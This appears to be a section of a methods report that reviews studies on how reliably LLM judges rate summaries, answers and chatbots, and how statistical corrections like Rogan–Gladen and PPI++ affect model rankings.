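If judges and people assess the same qualities in the same way, they should tend to find the same texts hard to rate. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this on 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open models with up to 14 billion parameters rated the same summaries.

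The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of a text from the habits of its raters. For two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1, the model is:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold for c

The researchers fitted the model separately to the human and LLM ratings. The model predicts each rating, and the average size of its errors measures how hard a summary was to judge on a given criterion. For example, if the model predicts that a strict rater will give a summary 3.4 for coherence and the rater gives it a 2, the error is 1.4 points. If most raters' scores are that far from the predictions, the summary counts as hard to judge, whatever its quality.

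The judges' estimates of summary quality correlated with the human estimates at a Spearman's rho of 0.371. For difficulty on individual criteria, the correlation was only 0.089. These two figures aren't fully comparable, because the quality estimates pool all four criteria. When difficulty was pooled the same way, the correlation was 0.176, still less than half the figure for quality.

The gap widened when Cong and colleagues used only the three expert raters and the seven judges with at least seven billion parameters. The correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but the correlation for difficulty on individual criteria was 0.092. Some of the gap may be noise, since an estimate of difficulty based on three people's errors can't be very precise.

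The differences between criteria are more informative. The researchers called a rating hard if its error was above the median for its group of raters:

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The judges were much less predictable than people when rating consistency, which requires checking claims against a source, as faithfulness does in long-document summaries. They were more predictable than people when rating coherence, but this does not necessarily make their coherence ratings more accurate, because judges that all reward the same smooth style would also be predictable.

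A classifier using surface features such as length, digits and negations could partly identify the summaries that were easy for people but hard for LLM judges. When comparing one of these summaries with any other, it ranked the right one higher 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The classifier is not accurate enough to send people only the difficult cases, but it might help decide which cases they check first.

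### The passages behind a verdict

An LLM judge can reach the correct verdict from the wrong evidence. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) examined this with Wikipedia articles, some as long as about 160,000 characters, in which people had marked every passage relevant to a search query. The judges were given a zero-shot prompt to decide whether each article was relevant, and a prompt with six worked examples to extract the relevant text.

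These results are for the 2009 collection. The irrelevant articles are those that search systems ranked among the best matches, so they were probably the easiest to mistake for relevant ones. Precision and recall compare the extracted text with the text that people had marked.

| Judge | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles rejected | Precision of passages | Recall of passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
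| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% | 52% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 78% | 58% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 81% | – | – |

Llama did very well on the relevant articles, but it also accepted most of the irrelevant ones. It also extracted too much text, taking more than half of the article in 81% of cases, which makes high recall easy to achieve. GPT-4.1-mini was more selective, but people had not marked about two-fifths of the text it extracted.

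Both models had lower precision when the relevant material was spread over several passages. GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 62% with one continuous passage and 50% with separate ones. Saha and colleagues also found that precision tended to fall when only a small part of a long article was relevant. Part of that decline comes from the measure itself, since a model that copied out a whole article would have a precision equal to the relevant share of its text. The result is still discouraging for judges of book summaries, where the evidence for one claim may lie in a few paragraphs several chapters apart.

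The experiment does not fully show whether the judges reached correct verdicts for the right reasons. The verdicts and the passages came from separate prompts, so the passages may not be the ones a judge relied on for its verdict. The human markings are also uncertain because little information remains about how well different people agreed on them.

### When reporting an error counts as making one

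A judge can answer its question correctly and still measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a case where this produced a false finding about how errors spread.

In the experiment, three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge compared the agents' messages with six true facts and flagged any statement that conflicted with one. When every agent could read the others' messages, the share of facts flagged rose from 28.9% to 55.4%. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers had interpreted a similar increase as errors spreading from one agent to another.

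But an agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has caught the error. The judge flagged such sentences anyway, because Lisbon conflicts with the true destination. Rodrigues therefore had three newer judges label each fact again, separating wrong values that an agent stated as its own from those that it attributed to another source. The change in the total is the sum of the changes in these two parts:

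change in all wrong values = change in asserted values + change in attributed values

0.200 = −0.021 + 0.220

Agents that could read one another's messages mentioned far more wrong values but did not assert more of them. Of 50 messages from the booking agent's teammates, none asserted the wrong destination according to a majority of the judges, and 49 attributed it to someone else.

This error was larger in the condition where agents saw more of each other's mistakes, so it created a difference between the two conditions by itself. Random errors would only have made them harder to compare. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that errors had spread, and it is unclear whether a small effect remains. In later trials, asserted errors fell by 5.1 percentage points if two judges had to agree on them, and rose by 1.6 points if either judge was enough. There are no human labels yet to show which result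 is closer to the truth.

The same confusion could affect summaries of long documents, although the experiment did not test any. Legal documents can include conflicting accounts of events, and characters in novels sometimes lie. A summary that reports a character's lie as a lie is more complete than one that leaves it out, but a judge looking for statements that conflict with the plot might mark it down. HELMET's precision score has a related problem, because it penalizes true sentences that the reference omits.

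### Could the human ratings be at fault?

Human ratings contain errors, so a judge that disagrees with them may be right. Some evidence for this comes from Cong and colleagues. When they replaced the full human panel with the three experts, the larger judges' correlation with human quality estimates rose from 0.408 to 0.688. The judges had not changed, so including the crowd workers' ratings had made them look considerably worse.

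A judge can also occasionally do better than a trained person. On one of the four English essay sets, the best judge's typical error was 2.63 points, slightly less than the 2.74 points that separated two trained markers. But this was the best of 11 judges, so the result may be due to chance. On the other three sets, even the best judge did worse than the markers, with an error of 3.54 points against 1.88 in the worst case.

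Researchers can estimate how much noise lowers a correlation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(human reliability × judge reliability)

If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.50 and the judge's scores are perfectly repeatable, correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.34 to 0.48. The correction makes almost no difference when the human ratings are highly reliable, as they were in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026). In that study, nine people and two small LLM judges scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two people was 0.967, and the reliability of the nine people's mean score was 0.996.

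| Judge | Correlation with the human mean | Same score in all three runs | Average leniency in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.275 | 97.3% | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.340 | 92.3% | 9.5 |

Noise in the human scores cannot explain correlations this low, and rerunning the judges would hardly have changed their scores, so this is a clear case of reliability without validity. It is an extreme case, though, because the answers came from a small GPT-2 model, far weaker than anything a developer would now evaluate. Such close agreement among nine people is also surprising on a 100-point scale.

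Higher agreement with human raters would not show that a judge measures quality if the raters share its biases. If the voters on MT-Bench partly rewarded length, a judge that ignored length would agree with them less but might measure quality better. The minimal edits reduce this problem. They still depend on human opinion, but comparing two nearly identical sentences is much easier than scoring a whole summary, and length and style are less likely to influence the answer.

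### What scored examples could change

Examples in the prompt could teach a judge how harshly people score. Sunkavalli instead used scored essays to correct the judges' scores afterwards, which gives some idea of how much better use of the scale can help. Subtracting the average difference between the judges' and people's scores on ten essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges still disagreed with people about which essays were better.

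The correction made a larger difference when scores were used to pass or fail essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed by their human scores but failed under the harshest inexpensive judge. After correction with 100 essays, this fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed under the judge when their human scores were too low. A scored example in the prompt might help more than this correction if it also helped the judge rank essays better, though the readability experiment gives little reason to expect a large gain in ranking.

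Examples can also show a model which text counts as relevant. Saha and colleagues offer the most direct evidence, using articles from which two other models had extracted almost no relevant text. They gave GPT-4o-mini different sets of six examples, each an article with the passages people had marked. They had chosen their best earlier set by article length.

| Examples in the prompt | Precision, 2009 collection | Precision, 2010 collection |
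|---|---|---|
| Best earlier set | 25.2% | 22.4% |
| Small relevant share of each article | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| Large relevant share of each article | 16.2% | 12.6% |

Examples in which people had marked only a small part of the article apparently made the model more selective, and examples with large marked parts made it less selective. The model may simply have copied less text, and without recall figures for these sets it is hard to tell how much relevant material it missed. The comparison also lacked a version without examples. Still, precision more than doubled from the worst set to the best, a large effect for a change of examples alone.

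Examples also seem well suited to showing the difference between asserting an error and reporting one. One could show a summary that repeats a character's lie as fact, and another a summary that identifies it as a lie. Rodrigues used written definitions instead, so it is unknown whether examples would work better.

It is less clear whether scored examples help a judge detect changes it would otherwise miss, because none of these studies compared the same judge's sensitivity with and without them. An example in which removing a hedge lowers the score might help the judge catch other removed hedges, or it might lead the judge to penalize harmless rewording. An experiment would therefore have to measure invariance to harmless rewording as well as sensitivity.

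The minimal-edit test also used single sentences with a little supporting context, not summaries of whole books. To extend it to novels, researchers could take a summary that a reader has already checked, change who commits a murder in one copy, reword the same sentence without changing its meaning in another, and see which edits alter the judge's score. Someone who knows the book could confirm each pair of sentences in a minute or two, so nobody would need to rate complete summaries.

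## From agreement on answers to trustworthy model rankings

A judge that misses most overstated claims can still rank models correctly, as long as it misses them equally often for every model. Validation studies usually can't show whether the miss rates are equal, because they pool answers from several models and report a single agreement figure.

### When a judge's errors differ between models

Suppose 70% of model A's answers are right and 60% of model B's. A judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. Statisticians call these rates sensitivity and specificity. (This is the medical sense of "sensitivity", which has nothing to do with edits.) The judge's acceptance rate for a model is:

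judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

A: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725

B: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.650

Both models look better than they are, and the 10-point gap shrinks to 7.5, but A still wins. Now suppose that B's mistakes are more plausible, so that the judge rejects only half of them:

B: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.770

B now wins by 4.5 points. The judge still gives the right verdict on about 84% of answers across both models, which many validation studies would report as a success.

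In this example, the ranking flips once the judge's specificity for B falls below about 61%. A much smaller drop can flip the ranking of closer models. If the true rates are 62% and 60%, a specificity of 76% for B instead of 80% is enough. To detect that difference in specificity, people would have to label about 930 wrong answers from each model, or roughly 2,400 answers per model in all.

Such differences do occur. In the German legal study, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded language models' answers much more generously than those written by people.

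On a scale with three or more scores, a judge that behaves the same way towards every model may still rank them wrongly. Suppose a judge gives a 3 to every answer that deserves a 2 or a 3, and a 1 to every answer that deserves a 1. Half of model A's answers deserve a 3 and half a 1, so its true average and the judge's average are both 2.0. Model B earns a 2 on 80% of its answers and a 1 on the rest. Its true average is 1.8, but the judge's is 2.6, so the judge ranks B above A. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that, in general, constant behaviour is enough to recover a ranking from two score levels, but not from three or more.

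### Correcting the acceptance rate

If people label a sample of answers, an evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates and work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Write p for the judged rate, θ for the true rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. Then:

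p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

p = θ(s + c − 1) + 1 − c

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For model A this gives 0.525/0.75, or 0.70. For model B, with its own specificity of 0.50, it gives 0.27/0.45, or 0.60. Both rates are correct. But if the evaluator measures the error rates only on A's answers and reuses them for B, B's corrected rate is 0.57/0.75, or 0.76, and its false lead over A grows from 4.5 points to 6.

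The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. When J is zero, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts. When J is below zero, the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. A small positive J is also a problem because the formula divides every error by it. With a J of 0.1, a one-point error in the judged rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate, and the corrected rate can fall below 0% or above 100%.

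The correction also works only if the judge's error rates on the labelled sample hold for the benchmark. Lee and colleagues show that the proportion of right answers can differ between the two, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. That condition would fail if the judge caught clumsily worded mistakes but missed fluent ones.

Sampling error in the human labels adds uncertainty, which the following variance takes into account:

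variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the labelled sample. In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels for a 95% confidence interval less than ten points wide. This example is favourable because the judged rate is 30% and the specificity is 70%, so the corrected rate is exactly zero and the formula cuts the interval off there.

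### Letting the human labels lead

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. A version called PPI++ estimates the true rate as:

estimate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

Suppose people accept 60 of 100 labelled answers and the judge accepts 77 of the same 100. On another 1,000 answers from the same model, the judge accepts 80%. With λ = 0.61, the estimate is 0.60 + 0.61 × 0.03, or about 0.62. The judge's 17-point leniency cancels out because it affects both of its rates. The remaining three-point difference suggests that the labelled answers were slightly worse than the rest.

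The value of λ depends on how informative the judge is. The best choice is approximately:

λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate comes to rely on the human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable in this case.

The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the three methods applied to the earlier example, with specificities of 80% for A and 50% for B. It assumes that people label 200 random answers from each model and that the judge scores so many more that its sampling error is negligible.

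| Method | Model A | Model B | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.4 | ±6.8 | ±9.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | ±5.3 | ±11.0 | ±12.2 |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 | ±5.8 | ±7.1 |

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the evaluator could not tell the true difference of 10 points from zero and would have done better to ignore the judge. PPI++ helps only when the judge scores many more answers than people do, and even then it helps less than the low price of judge scores might suggest. HELMET has only 100 novels, so 200 human labels would already cover two summaries of each.

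*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, bias correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. This is a problem for evaluating the newest models, since a clearly better judge may not exist.

### A correction that made the comparison worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested these methods on two sets of MMLU-Pro exam questions, where an answer key gives the true accuracy. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

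| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the raw scores already ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction more than doubled the error in the gap between the models. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the same error rates could not fit both.

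PPI++ identified the right winner in biology but greatly overestimated its lead. Doubling the human labels moved the estimate only to 14.2 and narrowed the interval to 9.0–19.5, which was still entirely above the true value. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave nearly the same overestimate. With a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, so perhaps Gemma 3 happened to do unusually well on those.

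The maths result shows how small validation studies can mislead. The two values of J, 0.40 and 0.52, did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a confident lead in what was almost a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J, all with confidence intervals. A statistically non-significant difference is necessary for sharing error rates, but not sufficient.

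### What averaging removes

A benchmark averages many answers per model, so random errors shrink and a judge with poor item-level agreement can still rank models well. The error in a model's average score is roughly:

error = leniency towards that model + random error per answer / √n

If a judge's random error is one point per answer on a five-point scale, averaging over 400 answers reduces it to 0.05 points. But if the judge scores one model 0.2 points too high relative to another, scoring more answers does not reduce that bias.

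An older experiment shows how well this can work when a judge is almost equally lenient toward every model. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. They also tried a simple program that accepted any answer containing the reference. They measured agreement on individual answers with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance and is similar to kappa. Mistral 7B reached only 0.66 and the program 0.64, while the human raters averaged 0.96 against their own majority. Yet Mistral 7B and the program ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people much more closely on individual answers but ranked the models no better.

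The task made a correct ranking fairly likely, since the nine models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo and many of the gaps between them were large. A program that rejects correct answers for their wording may also penalize all models about equally when the answers are short names and dates, but models can differ in far more ways when they write long summaries.

*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers usually validate judges in conditions unlike those in which developers use them, and tests judges on systems closer in capability. Subjective tasks are also difficult. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, Spearman correlations between the judges' rankings and human rankings were typically no higher than 0.35, and changing the judge often reordered the models.

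### Twenty-five models and a noisy human standard

When human ratings are noisy, a modest correlation across models can hide good agreement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is mainly about whether models describe their own behaviour accurately, but it also has useful data on this problem. The 25 models wrote 2,500 responses to everyday requests. Three judges, each with four scored examples in its prompt, rated the responses for five qualities, and no judge rated models from its own company. People rated 300 of the responses.

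People often disagreed about single responses, with intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.43. Contreras averaged each model's ratings and correlated the human averages with the judges' averages. The last column below applies the earlier correction for unreliable ratings, assuming the judges' averages have no noise.

| Quality | Human–judge correlation across models | Reliability of human averages | Corrected correlation |
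|---|---|---|---|
| Caution and refusals | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

For four of the five qualities, noise in the human averages could explain much of the apparent disagreement. These estimates are rough because there were only 25 models. For caution, the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.84 before correction. The judges had no zero-shot version, so the results don't show what effect the four examples had.

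Contreras suspects that the judges relied too heavily on length, because their verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, while human ratings had a correlation of only 0.44. The same correction raises the human correlation to about 0.79, so noise may also explain much of that difference.

### Five judges and nine chatbots

Several researchers have compared judges' rankings of systems with human rankings. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue that checking a judge answer by answer, without considering which system wrote each answer, overlooks factors that affect how systems are ranked. They evaluated 48 judge setups against a leaderboard based on human preferences and, according to Han and Kim, found that a judge's quality on individual answers can differ from its quality at ranking systems.

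Han and Kim compared agreement on answers with agreement on model rankings, using the same 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Five LLM judges voted on every pair with the answers shown in both orders. The researchers then ranked the nine chatbots by the users' votes and by each judge's votes.

| Judge | Kappa with users' votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Chatbot pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 |
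|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

Flash-Lite ranked the chatbots nearly as people did, despite a kappa of only 0.30. The kappas are low partly because the human standard was a single user's vote on each pair of answers. Luna's ranking was not much better than a random one, which would put 18 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order on average.

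The two large Claude models did worse than the two cheap judges at the top of the table. Han and Kim point out that this shows which judges' preferences were closer to those of Arena users, not which judges' verdicts were more correct. The order of the judges might be quite different on a benchmark of factual accuracy.

Collecting more verdicts helped only when a judge already tended to prefer the chatbot that users preferred. For 23 pairs of chatbots with a fairly clear human preference, the researchers repeatedly sampled 25, 50 and 100 verdicts to see how many a judge needed to pick the users' favourite at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. Sonnet did not reach 95% at any sample size on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

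Checking one judge against another was not a reliable safeguard either. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the users' favourite on 22 of 23 pairs, and both got the same pair wrong. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven of them. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and no conclusion on the other 15 pairs. A developer with no human labels would see two judges agreeing in both cases and could not tell the cases apart.

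Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite also favoured their own companies' chatbots more than the users did, while Haiku favoured its own company's less and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. Averaging cannot remove this kind of bias. The study covered only nine chatbots and excluded anything longer than 6,000 tokens, so the judges could lean differently on long summaries.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

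The tests for replacing a human rater instead check whether a judge's labels are as good as those of one more person. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues compares the judge with each human rater in turn, while *AltRA-Test* places the judge's rating among those of a small human panel.

In each round, *AltRA-Test* draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human ratings per item. It calculates agreement, usually with Krippendorff's alpha, before and after the judge's rating replaces one of the three. It then subtracts the first agreement score from the second and adds a margin. After several hundred rounds, the judge passes if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

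The margin for a panel of three is:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If people agree at 0.60, the test allows agreement to fall by up to 0.04 when the judge replaces one of them. The margin is larger where people disagree more, which suits subjective tasks but makes the test unreliable when the ratings are almost random. In simulations, a judge that assigned labels at random passed at least 62% of the time when human agreement was below 0.05. It never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, and the researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

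An image dataset with known answers can be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. However, *AltRA-Test* and the older test gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases across nine datasets that suited both. On one set of texts labelled for irony, nine judges passed *AltRA-Test* and none passed the older test.

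The experiments also compared zero-shot and few-shot judging across 18 judges and 20 datasets, far more than any of the earlier studies. Zero-shot judges passed in 37.3% of 201 cases, and judges with five examples passed in 35.3%, a difference of four cases. A majority vote over three prompts (zero-shot, few-shot and one that asked for reasoning) passed most often, at 41.3%. The effect of adding examples depended on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 65% of datasets without examples and 80% with them, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 41% to 29%.

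Pass rates may not show changes in agreement that are too small to alter the result. The table averages the mixed panel's agreement over the 11 judges that read text.

| Dataset | People only | Zero-shot judge | Judge with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of news summaries (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

On the Loneliness dataset, examples helped all 11 judges, but they all still failed because none came near the human level. On the news summaries, which are the closest of the 20 datasets to this report's subject, examples lowered agreement for eight judges and raised it for two. These figures understate how much the judges changed, since only one in three ratings comes from the judge.

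The researchers also varied the number of randomly chosen examples from zero to 15 on five datasets. In most cases, the results changed little beyond three to five examples, and only four pass-or-fail outcomes changed after the fifth. The exceptions were the irony texts, where the number of examples mattered more, and a set of speech recordings, where two Gemini models kept improving up to 15 examples.

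### Why a replacement test does not certify a ranking

A judge can pass a replacement test on pooled answers and still score one model unfairly. *AltRA-Test* reports a similar problem with groups of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed when panels were drawn from all raters, but only one passed when the researchers required a pass within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

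To rank models, it makes sense to split the answers by the model that wrote them. About 100 answers were often enough for the test, and each needs at least three human ratings, so testing ten models with 100 answers each would require 3,000 ratings. At FABLES's rate of $40 per summary, this would cost $120,000, not counting the time spent reading the novels.

Even ten passes would not establish the ranking of closely matched models, because the margin allows a small loss of agreement for each model, and the judge's errors could favour one model and disadvantage another. Replacement tests also cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with the human raters.

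### The audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* covers more judges than any other study here. It reports about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges from nine companies on three benchmarks. For every judge, raw agreement with people on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.511, and its raw agreement was 0.849.

Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap that the researchers attribute to it. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. Their raw agreement figure excludes every pair that people called a tie. If the kappa includes those pairs, 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. So the judges' difficulty with ties probably accounts for much of the gap.

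The audit's comparison between benchmarks is more convincing. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer, MT-Bench uses human preferences, and RewardBench contains pairs with one preferred answer.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
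| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |

Llama ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Some of the other changes in rank mean little, because all 21 judges were within 0.14 of each other on MT-Bench. Still, a judge that follows people's preferences well may be poor at finding errors. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (2025) similarly found, across 11 models and 20 datasets, that performance varied with the quality being rated, the raters' expertise and whether a person or a model wrote the text.

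The audit also found that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and strongly biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but the share of its verdicts that favoured the answer in one position was 19 points away from an even split. The researchers turned their findings into a validation protocol with five steps:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
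2. Show each pair in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored replies.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These are reasonable minimum checks for a judge that compares short answers. Two of them do not apply to judges that score one summary at a time, like HELMET's, because there is no pair whose order could matter. The protocol has no equivalent check for leniency, and it does not include error rates by model or a comparison of the judge's ranking with a human one.

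For long documents, a validation study would also have to record whether the judge received the full source, a reference or a shortened text, and test whether its accuracy changes with length or the position of the evidence. It would need to report the number of documents as well as answers, since 200 verdicts about five novels are much weaker evidence than 200 verdicts about 200 novels. The audit used only short English texts, so its results cannot replace these checks.

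Few-shot prompts need further tests. The audit used a single prompt template, and repeated runs at temperature 0 do not show how much the scores depend on the chosen examples. To measure this, a developer would need to test several sets of examples and a matching zero-shot judge, as in the prompt experiments. The developer would also have to remeasure the per-model error rates for each prompt, because a new set of examples can change the judge's leniency towards one model more than towards another.
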